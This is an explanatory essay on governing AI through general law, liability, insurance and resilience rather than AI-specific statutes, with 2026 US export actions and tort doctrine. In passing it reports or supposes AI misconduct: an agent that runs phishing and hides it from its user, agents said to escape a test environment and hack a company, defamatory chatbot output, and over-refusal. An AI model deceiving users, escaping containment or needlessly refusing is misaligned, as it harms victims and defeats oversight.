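# Governing AI without AI-specific rules: general law, self-governance, better institutions and resilience

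## What counts as an AI-specific rule, and what the alternatives are

AI governance covers the ways societies steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Laws written for AI are the most visible of these. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to a count cited in *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills covered subjects from deepfakes to loss of control over AI systems.

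Many people who want AI to turn out well doubt that AI-specific laws are the way to achieve that. Some think existing law already covers most of the harm. Others expect legislatures to move too slowly, or expect the industry to shape whatever they pass. The alternatives they favour range from lawsuits and professional norms to safer designs and preparation for accidents. Comparing these options requires distinguishing rules about AI from everything else, which is harder than it looks.

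### The definition

An AI-specific rule is a binding public rule whose duties apply because something is an AI system or model. This definition excludes voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, and a company's own policies, however strict. It also excludes general law, such as the law on negligence, fraud, product liability and computer misuse, which applies whatever technology someone uses. For example, a swindler who clones a voice with AI commits the same fraud as one who imitates the voice without it.

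Sector rules cover one field of activity, such as aviation or medicine, and apply to AI only when it is used in that field. They count as general law here unless legislators or regulators add duties specific to AI.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, are clear examples of AI-specific rules. Both require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties for those that do not. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysis. In the United States the term usually refers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model can lose its frontier status as newer models surpass it. Developers increasingly sell their models as agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves, such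 as running programs or sending messages.

### Hard cases

A rough test is to strike every mention of AI from a rule and see whether the duty survives.

US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, and diagnosis is one such use. Software that looks for tumours in medical scans therefore falls under device law whether it uses a neural network or rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Because the duty applies with or without AI, this is a sector rule applied to AI. If the regulator added a binding requirement for learning systems alone, such as a new test after every retraining, that requirement would be AI-specific, but the rest of device law would not.

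The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive lists software among the products whose makers must pay for damage from defects. The rule is general even though it names a technology, because it applies equally to a spreadsheet and a chatbot. California's AB 1008 is closer to being AI-specific. It amended the state's general privacy statute and mentions AI by name, but the legislature presented it as clarifying that existing protections cover personal information in the output of AI systems. If the older statute already covered that information, AB 1008 restates general law, but if a court would have read the statute more narrowly, the amendment created a new duty for AI.

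Voluntary standards can become AI-specific rules. Frontier developers were publishing safety frameworks before any statute required it. SB 53 then made publication a legal duty for large developers, though the companies still write the frameworks themselves. A voluntary standard can also gain legal weight without an AI-specific rule, because a judge in a negligence case can treat it as evidence of what a careful company does.

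### June 2026: general law as a switch

In June 2026 the US government disclaimed any licensing system for AI. Ten days later it took two models off the market, almost certainly using general law.

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. The White House then planned an order to set up a voluntary reporting system for advanced models. Axios reported in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that President Trump delayed the order, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a slimmer version, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It has the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests to help decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier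 models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Section 4 of the order instead directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal statutes, including those on computer intrusion and wire fraud, against people who use AI to break into computers. The order therefore contained a non-binding AI-specific scheme for developers as well as a reminder that general law applies to everyone.

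In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The instruction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, as the law professor Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

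The two sides gave very different reasons. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic) had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. It also said the letter gave no details of the security concern.

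The government also did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which restrict the sale of sensitive goods and "technology" abroad. They also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The regulations let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

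Existing export law fits remote access awkwardly because a model's weights (the billions of numbers that make it up) stay on the developer's servers when a customer queries it. A commentary in Tech Policy Press describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Commerce could answer that foreign rivals can copy much of a model by asking it enough questions and training their own on the replies. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds that the nearest analogies in the regulations weaken that argument, partly because merely potential access does not count as a release. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

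No court settled the point, because the parties negotiated. Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. On 30 June Commerce wrote that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Cybersecurity News's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Global access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic also proposed an industry-wide framework for scoring the severity of jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Anthropic's *Newsroom*. The framework would be a voluntary standard that arose partly from a coercive order.

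OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. The White House finalised its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" and points out that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, he argues that the steps together amount to licensing, even though no single step does.

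Conner's inference seems sound, even though he works for a progressive think tank that is openly hostile to the administration and OpenAI did formally consent. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products for more than two weeks has good reason to treat a request as a condition.

If Rozenshtein is right about its legal basis, the June directive applied general law as defined above, because export regulations cover chips and machine tools as well as models. Washington had no AI-specific statute to act under and no published threshold for how dangerous a model must be to warrant restriction. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects to the use of export law for a purpose it was never designed to serve. Anthropic and Conner both say the government should be able to restrict a dangerous model, but under a statute with clear procedures, which would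 be an AI-specific rule.

### Before the harm and after it

Both AI-specific and general measures can act before harm occurs, which lawyers call *ex ante*, or afterwards, which they call *ex post*. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, use this distinction to sort the governance of new technologies into four approaches.

Risk analysis and precaution both apply before harm occurs. In risk analysis, regulators estimate how likely and how bad a harm is, then reduce the risk to an acceptable or cost-effective level. The data may not support a reliable estimate. Marchant and Stevens cite a case in which estimates of the danger from dioxins and furans differed 1,600-fold on the same experimental evidence, depending on the assumptions. A new technology can also produce harms that nobody thought to estimate. Precaution means holding a technology back until someone shows it to be safe enough.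 Its advocates have seldom specified how much doubt should trigger a restriction or how much proof should lift it, and they tend to leave out the benefits lost by going without the technology.

Liability and resilience are ex post, meaning they deal with harm after it happens. Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to absorb harm and keep functioning. Neither depends on predicting the harm correctly, which makes them very attractive for a technology as unpredictable as AI. Marchant and Stevens recommend a mix of all four approaches, with more weight on resilience than governments have usually given it. They accept that the case for precaution is much stronger where the likely harm is serious and irreversible.

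The categories overlap a little in practice. Marchant and Stevens note that resilience often needs advance planning, since a backup system is of little use if engineers start building it after the failure. Curl and Rozenshtein make a similar point about liability, which compensates victims afterwards but also gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand. They add that companies bear the initial costs of ex ante rules and usually pass them on to customers, while under ex post rules victims bear the loss until a slow and uncertain legal process compensates them, if it does.

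The distinction of timing cuts across the one between general and AI-specific rules:

| | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| AI-specific rule | Duty to publish a safety framework | Duty to report a critical safety incident |
| General law | Medical-device approval, export licences | Negligence suits, fraud prosecutions |

Someone can therefore oppose all the AI-specific rules in the top row and still support acting early, for example through strict approval of medical devices.

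### The alternatives

The main alternatives to AI-specific rules are these:

- General law relies on courts and regulators to apply existing duties to AI, on the reasoning that most harms are old harms done with a new tool.
- Liability and insurance put a price on harm, through damages after the event and premiums before it.
- Under self-regulation, companies write rules for themselves and apply them to themselves.
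- Researchers, professions and user communities can set norms from the bottom up and enforce them through reputation, publication and employment.
- Built-in safeguards are limits that engineers design into an AI system or the infrastructure it runs on.
- Developers can build narrow AI, trained for one task or domain such as driving or predicting protein structures, in place of general-purpose models.
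- Better institutional epistemics means that organisations form more accurate beliefs about AI, for example through forecasting, and use them when they decide.
- General risk management and resilience prepare a society for shocks of many kinds, whether or not AI causes them.

People often call these approaches "non-technical", even when they lead to engineering work such as safeguards and system design, because they work by changing who decides and under what incentives. Anthropic voluntarily launched Fable 5 with safeguards against misuse, monitoring for attacks and 30-day retention of customer data. It strengthened the cyber safeguards after the Commerce Department intervened. An insurer could have demanded the same changes as a condition of cover, or a court could have made their absence expensive. The engineering might be identical in each case, but different people would make the decision,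 and they would have different reasons to keep or drop the safeguard.

### Three yardsticks

The alternatives can be compared on three criteria. Speed is how soon an approach responds to a new capability or harm. Scope is which harms and actors it covers. Robustness to capture is how hard it is for the industry to shape the approach to serve its own interests.

The June directive did very well on speed, since it took effect within hours. Its scope was tiny. It covered two models from one company, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict others with comparable cyber abilities. Its resistance to capture is harder to judge. Critics worried less that the industry had influenced the rule than that officials were using it to retaliate against a company they disliked, which is a different failure and can happen even when a rule resists capture well.

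Whether governance is "slow" depends on how fast the technology changes. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks this with a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The tasks are largely software work. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, according to METR's update on its methods (2026). By November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

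At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, models' time horizons grow by a factor of about 3.2 in six months and about 100 in two years. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the two-year factor would have been about 11. Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024 and then delayed it until at least June 2026. At the current pace, models released after a gap that long would have time horizons more than a hundred times as long as those of the models legislators had in mind.

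The trend itself looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long humans take over each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Because growth compounds, a doubling time 10% longer would still turn the hundredfold increase into about 67-fold, and one 10% shorter would turn it into about 170-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon a hundred times longer also doesn't mean a hundred times the danger, since plenty of harm doesn't require a long task. The figure is useful for judging how far a response would lag behind the technology. A route that takes two years to respond, whatever its other merits, will be responding to models from six or seven doublings ago.

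## The argument for relying on general law

In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) makes one of the fullest recent cases for leaving AI to general law. He argues that lawmakers cannot foresee how a technology will develop, and that the rules they write for it anyway go out of date and are hard to repeal. He also argues that general law already covers fraud, defamation, negligence and discrimination, whatever tools people use. He concludes that legislatures should hold back and let courts fit old law to new facts, one case at a time.

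Dickinson accepts that the law must change, but only seldom and in general terms. By default, he would let companies release a new technology until it demonstrably harms someone. He also expects the largest technology companies to shape any rules made for them. This worry about capture would apply even if lawmakers could predict the future perfectly.

### What lawmakers cannot know

The first step rests on what economists call the knowledge problem, which Friedrich Hayek described in 1937 and developed in 1945. To write the best possible rule for self-driving cars, legislators would need to know what the sensors and software can do. They would also need to know how drivers in each town treat one another, how much risk people will accept for convenience, and what the local roads and weather are like. Experts could in principle supply the technical facts, but nobody can collect the rest, because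 people hold much of it as habit and know-how, and some of it doesn't exist until they have to choose. Dickinson gives the example of insuring his new house against fire, where even he didn't know how much cover he wanted until he had to decide.

Even the technical facts can remain unsettled. Researchers have studied moderate drinking for about a century and still disagree about whether it is harmful, and Dickinson doubts that legislators will do better with generative AI. A law against deepfake political adverts will protect some voters from deception but also deter some parody, and he thinks nobody knows which effect is larger.

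Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, makes the related complaint that people point to the failings of AI companies and conclude that government should step in, without checking whether a real government, short of expertise and slow to react, would do any better. This objection is fair, but it also applies to courts. A judge deciding whether a chatbot's maker took reasonable care needs technical knowledge, and AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that courts and state attorneys general may lack it. A reply from the Institute for Law & AI agrees that the concern is important but defends liability, partly because it can work even when people disagree about how likely a harm is.

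Dickinson answers that courts work with known facts and hear from two sides, each with a reason to explain those facts well. This is an advantage over guessing in advance, but courts have it only after someone has suffered harm, noticed it, traced it to a defendant and found the money to sue. A small harm spread over millions of people may never lead anyone to sue.

The knowledge problem also matters less when the stakes are higher. Hayek was writing about how to find the arrangement that best balances everyone's costs and preferences. Legislators need much less information to forbid something whose downside is plainly intolerable. Dickinson describes a history of feared technologies, from the printing press to comic books and lifts, in which he says the catastrophes never came. That history is weak evidence about a technology whose worst case might be an engineered pandemic, for which a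 remedy after the event would be nearly worthless.

### Why specific rules age

Technology often changes faster than law, which scholars call the pacing problem. Legislators must then choose between acting before they have the facts and not acting at all. Ossification, the gradual slowing of rulemaking, makes this worse. Over the decades, US agencies have had to add more analysis, consultation and legal review to each new rule, so they write fewer rules and rarely update old ones. Many turn instead to guidance and informal enforcement, which are quicker but harder for the public to check.

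Dickinson uses early lift laws as a comic example. Legislatures specified the strength of the ropes and the design of the brakes. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating a lift that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour. Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Courts already required building owners to take reasonable care, the same standard they applied to haystacks and other hazards.

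A legal requirement can be a rule, such as a speed limit, or a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because someone must settle the details in advance, but it takes less work to apply, because nobody has to settle them again in each case. Most drivers prefer posted limits, and companies often like definite rules for the same reason. Dickinson grants this, but argues that their advantage shrinks when the facts change faster than anyone can rewrite the rules.

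His main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to catch hackers. The Act made it a crime to enter certain computers, mainly the government's, without permission or beyond the permission given. In 1996 Congress extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. As computers became common, the Act's wording could be read to cover everyday behavior. If an employer's policy banned personal use, an employee who checked her own email at work had arguably exceeded her permission and committed a federal crime. Companies used the Act to sue over ordinary business disputes, and prosecutors could choose to charge almost anyone who had misused a computer.

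Federal appeals courts disagreed about this reading for years, until the Supreme Court settled the question in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had looked up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work, but he did it for private reasons, which his department forbade. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not broken the Act, because it covers people who obtain information they have no right to obtain, and he had misused information he had access to. The majority noted that the government's reading could make it a crime to embellish an online dating profile.

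The story shows that a statute can outgrow its purpose, but it is awkward evidence for Dickinson's conclusion. The statute's broad, vague wording caused the trouble, and such wording is closer to a standard than to a rule about rope strength. Courts, the institution he wants to rely on, fixed the problem 35 years after the original Act. Computer-misuse law is also part of the general law on which the executive order of June 2026 relies.

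Technology-neutral drafting doesn't stop laws from becoming outdated either. Dickinson himself reports that Congress tried to write the 1976 Copyright Act in neutral terms, but that home video recorders and then streaming still led to disputes its drafters had not foreseen. Specific statutes can also change, as when Colorado postponed its AI Act before it took effect. Any law seems to become outdated when technology is used in ways its drafters never imagined. The better argument for general law is that courts can extend "reasonable care" to a new machine without new legislation, although they may be slow to do so.

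### What old law already covers

The third step is the easiest to support. Websites that show false countdown timers or invented shortages break consumer law against deception, even if legislators wrote it before anyone had heard of "dark patterns". For physical injury, courts can apply the law of negligence, which Ramakrishnan calls the "most general and flexible cause of action" in the common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case.

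Lyons (2025) argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that a candidate rejected because of his race suffers the same harm whether the cause is a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a badly designed algorithm. He therefore objects to New York City's rule that employers must commission yearly bias audits before using AI tools to help them hire. Large companies can afford audits more easily than start-ups, and the requirement may push employers back towards human judgement, which has biases of its own.

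But a rejected candidate seldom knows that software rejected them, let alone how it treated the other applicants. Lyons points out that people can test and audit an algorithm in ways they cannot test a supervisor. That is also a good argument for requiring audits. General law already forbids the discrimination, and an audit produces evidence that a victim could use to enforce that law.

General law can also be poorly suited to AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours relying on general law, concedes that existing rules may prove unsuitable for AI and that agencies may overreach. The June directive against Anthropic would be an example, if Rozenshtein is right about its legal basis. In June 2026 the Cato Institute also blamed Europe's data protection law for keeping some AI products out of the market early on. That law applies whether or not anyone uses AI, so it counts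 as general law here. People who want AI to develop freely therefore cannot assume that general law will always restrict it less than AI-specific rules would.

### Neutral about technology, but not necessarily old

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) share some of Dickinson's instincts but offer the most useful challenge to him. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* compares technology-neutral rules, which govern activities and their consequences, with technology-specific rules, which govern how a system works. They find that general-purpose AI differs in four ways from the systems that regulators had in mind over the past decade.

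Those older systems each did one job. A developer might train a model to predict which tenants would pay their rent, and both the developer and the landlord knew what it was for. An auditor could run the model on held-back records with known outcomes and count its mistakes for each group of people. A general-purpose model may screen tenants, draft contracts and write children's stories, each with different risks. Because it has no set task, an auditor has no obvious test to run, and scores on general benchmarks are often a poor guide to a particular use.

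Another difference is that general-purpose models raise questions in fields that tenant screening hardly touched, such as libel, copyright in a system's output and biological weapons, and each field has its own experts and legal traditions. The last difference is that responsibility is harder to assign. One company trains the model, another adapts it and a third builds it into an app. The first company may be unable to foresee the harm, and courts usually hesitate to hold people liable for what they could not foresee.

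Wang and colleagues mostly argue against new law aimed at the models themselves and recommend regulating uses and impacts instead. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so a rule about the model can rely on little except technical measures, such as the computing power used to train it. A threshold of that kind can cover a harmless climate model and miss a cheap misinformation bot. Developers can also design around it, much as seed producers did when the European Union restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA. The producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which may be just as risky.

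Wang and colleagues allow technology-specific rules as a last resort. Neutral rules must be impractical for the risk, which must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. The benefits of the specific rule must also outweigh its harms. They think rules on catastrophic misuse might qualify, as might a requirement that image generators block sexual images of real people.

Their advice supports only half of Dickinson's position. They agree with him that law should generally be about conduct rather than machinery, but this principle of technology neutrality doesn't determine whether a judge or a legislature should make the law, or whether it should apply before or after the harm. A legislature could, for example, pass a new statute on tenant screening that applies equally to neural networks and paper forms.

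Wang and colleagues also point out that an old law can fail even while it remains in force. Biosecurity rules control dangerous materials and laboratories, and they work partly because few people know how to make a weapon. If AI spreads that knowledge, the rules will protect people less. They think the physical barriers would probably survive, so regulators need to work out which barrier each law depends on. A court would be unlikely to discover this from an ordinary lawsuit until the barrier had already failed.

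### A chatbot that defames someone

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a named person embezzled money. Dickinson, drawing on the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that defamation law can deal with this without any changes. The law has never required a human to write the offending words. In 1983 a Georgia court considered a phone book that had misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". The error could support a libel claim regardless of how it occurred. The defendant must have published the statement and been at fault. A chatbot's maker could be at fault for using a defective design when a better one was available, or for learning about the falsehood and leaving it up.

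Something very similar happened to Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate. When a journalist asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit, the chatbot wrongly stated that Walters was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI in 2023, apparently the first such case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). He lost in May 2025. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and the journalist admitted he had not believed the output, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). The judge added that Walters, as a public figure, had to prove "actual malice" and could not, as reported in Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025). Actual malice would mean that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

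The judge rejected the idea that a company is automatically liable for everything its model makes up. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the ruling as also implying that taking steps against such errors rules out actual malice. If other courts agree, public figures will find these suits very hard to win. He also warns that whenever courts refer to industry standards, the parties must argue about what the industry and its standards are, which is expensive.

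The activist Robby Starbuck has got further. He sued Google in October 2025, alleging that its chatbot Bard had spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the case proceed. She called it "a new frontier for defamation law" but said ordinary precedents governed the early stages, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Dickinson would predict this ruling, although the judge has not found Google liable. The case also illustrates the delay, since Google had already replaced Bard with Gemini.

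An AI-specific rule might have done no better. In 2024, New Hampshire made it illegal to distribute a deepfake to defame or embarrass someone, among other aims. That law would probably not have helped Walters, because a mistaken text summary is not usually considered a deepfake and nobody at OpenAI set out to defame him. The statute was a poor fit for false text generated by mistake, which is the kind of mismatch Dickinson expects.

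A better-designed rule could require chatbot operators to correct a false statement about a named person within, say, ten days of a complaint. The victim would not have to prove that anyone believed the falsehood, or pay for two years of litigation. But operators could easily avoid trouble by suppressing true but unflattering statements whenever someone complained. Zhang sees a more extreme version of this problem in China, whose 2023 measures on generative AI contain a long list of forbidden content. He argues that such a strict standard leads chatbots to refuse harmless requests.

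For this harm, general law looks like a reasonable starting point, and a duty to correct errors after notice would be a modest addition. AI agents are a harder case because they may act in ways that no person chose. Existing law places duties on persons, so the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares telling an AI to obey the law with telling a cow to do so. Courts can still hold the owner or developer responsible if the claimant can show fault. In July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a legal form for companies that run autonomously, which Claims Journal says would give such firms corporate personhood. That would create a new legal category rather than have courts extend an existing one.

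### Governments that rely on existing law

Some US states have preferred to explain existing law. The Massachusetts attorney general issued an advisory on how the state's consumer protection, discrimination and data security laws apply to AI. Under Utah's statute, using AI is no defence to a consumer protection claim. Lyons praises both states for relying on general law, but Utah also requires companies to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI, which is a light but AI-specific duty.

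Several national governments took similar positions in 2025 and early 2026. In its AI strategy of July 2025, New Zealand chose a light-touch approach based on existing law, such as privacy and consumer protection law. Singapore published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. The UK asks existing regulators to apply five non-statutory principles in their own fields. Its ministers promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025. In October 2025 they proposed an "AI Growth Lab", in which companies could test products with some existing rules relaxed.

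Japan and India show that the line between relying on general law and making AI-specific rules can blur. Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in May 2025, but the Act sets no penalties and relies on guidance and cooperation. India's governance guidelines of November 2025 called a separate AI law unnecessary for now. Three months later, the government amended its internet rules to require labels on synthetic audio and video. A country can evidently rely mainly on existing law and still add narrow rules when a particular harm becomes pressing.

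There is little evidence about how well these policies work. They are new, and a difference in harm between Singapore and Colorado, for example, would reflect their courts and how people there use AI as much as their choice of law. Individual cases offer a little more evidence. US courts have used professional rules much older than chatbots to sanction lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that AI had invented. Those rules work well here because the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to check the citations, and the judge who receives the false brief can punish whoever signed it.

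## Liability and insurance

Someone injured by an AI system has a harder task than a judge who receives a false brief, because the injured person must work out who was responsible, prove it and then collect compensation. Most of these claims fall under tort law, the branch of general law that requires people to compensate those they wrongfully harm.

### Three grounds for a claim

Negligence is the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, according to the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A victim who sues for negligence must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury.

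Strict liability makes defendants pay for harm they cause, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand. Courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that put others at serious risk even when people take care. They have generally not applied it to selling dangerous products such as guns, so a developer that releases a risky model would probably escape strict liability unless a legislature changed the law.

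Product liability makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products. If one bottle in a batch has a cracked neck, the maker is liable without proof of carelessness. A chatbot's flaw is usually in every copy, so a court would treat it as a defect in the design. Some courts ask whether a safer design would have been worth its cost, which is close to asking about negligence. Others ask whether the product was less safe than consumers expect. Courts also have not settled whether software is a product or a service. If it is a service, ordinary negligence would apply.

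*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) describes a harm that might not be covered by any of these. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent works out that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. The victims cannot blame the user, who had no way of knowing. To win a negligence claim against the developer, they would have to identify a specific precaution it should have taken. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence law seldom imposes a duty to protect people from purely financial or emotional harm. Product liability has a similar gap.

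Product liability also depends on a sale or something like one. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, and California has since sued OpenAI over the incident. The harm came from OpenAI's own testing, so product liability would fit it badly. Negligence does not require a sale, so it covers careless testing too.

### The negligence calculation

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm.

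Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on safeguards that cut the chance of a $1 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguards would reduce the expected harm from $10 million to $5 million, saving more than they cost, so a developer that leaves them out is negligent. Real juries rarely see such precise figures. Under California's standard instruction, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation.

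A developer that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little incentive to prevent it. A firm with $100 million in assets can lose no more than $100 million, however large the harm. Under strict liability, the safeguards cut the firm's own expected loss from $1 million to $0.5 million, so it will not spend $2 million on them. Negligence gives it a slightly better incentive, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing and so avoids the whole $1 million, but that is still less than the safeguards cost.

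| Developer's own expected saving from the $2 million safeguards | Firm that can pay $1 billion | Firm with $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Negligence | $10 million | $1 million |

The safeguards would save the firm money only if it had more than $200 million under negligence, or more than $400 million under strict liability. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Frontier developers have far more money than that, but they could also cause far more harm.

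Ramakrishnan argues for negligence liability because a developer could cause more damage than it can pay for. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in damage. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Under strict liability, a firm that cared only about money would stop at the basic regime. He argues that negligence liability gives it a significant incentive to adopt the better ones.

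His example supports this for the advanced regime, but only if the firm expects a court to accept that regime as reasonable. The firm would then spend $50 million and owe nothing, whereas the basic regime would cost it $10 million plus an expected loss of $50 million. Neither rule would lead the firm to adopt the comprehensive regime. With no safety measures, its expected loss is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so it would never spend $200 million on the comprehensive regime, even though that would prevent $3.8 billion in expected harm. A court that applied Hand's formula strictly would require the comprehensive regime, and the firm would then do best to buy the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

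Real companies also have staff with consciences, reputations to protect and directors who don't want to preside over a disaster. Ramakrishnan adds that under a negligence rule, unlike under strict liability, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that better testing offers some protection from ruin.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Most scholars who write about AI liability want a stricter standard than negligence. Ramakrishnan disagrees, mainly because general-purpose models bring large benefits that their developers cannot charge for. A developer that had to pay for every harm would therefore hold back useful features.

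Most people who ask an AI model about the safe dose of a common medicine want to avoid an overdose, but a few may want to harm themselves. Under strict liability, the developer would pay whenever an answer contributed to self-harm, so it would have good reason to make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified.

Weil and others reply that governments could subsidise beneficial AI instead of weakening liability. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't affect whether the developer lets its model answer the medicine question, because the developer would receive the money either way. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would help, and it is hard to imagine a government running one.

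He wants courts to expand the duty of care in negligence law to cover some financial and emotional harm when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. The developer of the phishing agent would then owe the agent's victims a duty to take reasonable care.

Juries should also be free to infer that a developer was careless from the fact that its model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to kill himself. Judges already allow similar inferences for accidents of a kind that ordinarily result from negligence. Victims would no longer need an expert witness to get their case to a jury, which matters because many people with the right expertise used to work for frontier developers, may still own shares in them, or rely on them for access to models. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

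### The penalty for looking

Ramakrishnan thinks liability of any kind can discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. A company that tests its model for a danger creates records that may help a victim prove the model caused an injury. The records may also show that the company knew about the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages, an extra payment meant to punish and deter. Makers of toxic substances have long had the same incentive not to investigate.

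He considers this especially serious for AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. If a frontier developer chooses not to find out whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, outsiders may be unable to find out for themselves.

Liability can also encourage developers to release models in a riskier way. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it. If it publishes the weights instead, a hacking victim may never be able to show which model the attacker used, which makes it harder to hold the developer liable. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury can count the careless release itself against the developer.

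This argument rests more on incentives and the history of other industries than on evidence of how frontier developers decide what to test. Testing and disclosure can also help a defendant. When the family of a teenager sued OpenAI over his death, the company cited its published safety scorecard as evidence of care. But by then it had an incident to defend, and deciding whether to test is harder earlier, when a test might reveal a problem that nobody has noticed.

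Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that failed to look for harm or to hire independent investigators, and could make directors personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that these measures would be enough. He concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate their risks, and must give independent bodies the power to check that they do.

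In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature and that the government should build on tort law instead. He has since changed his mind and now thinks that dangerous capabilities have begun to emerge.

### Weil's case for strict liability

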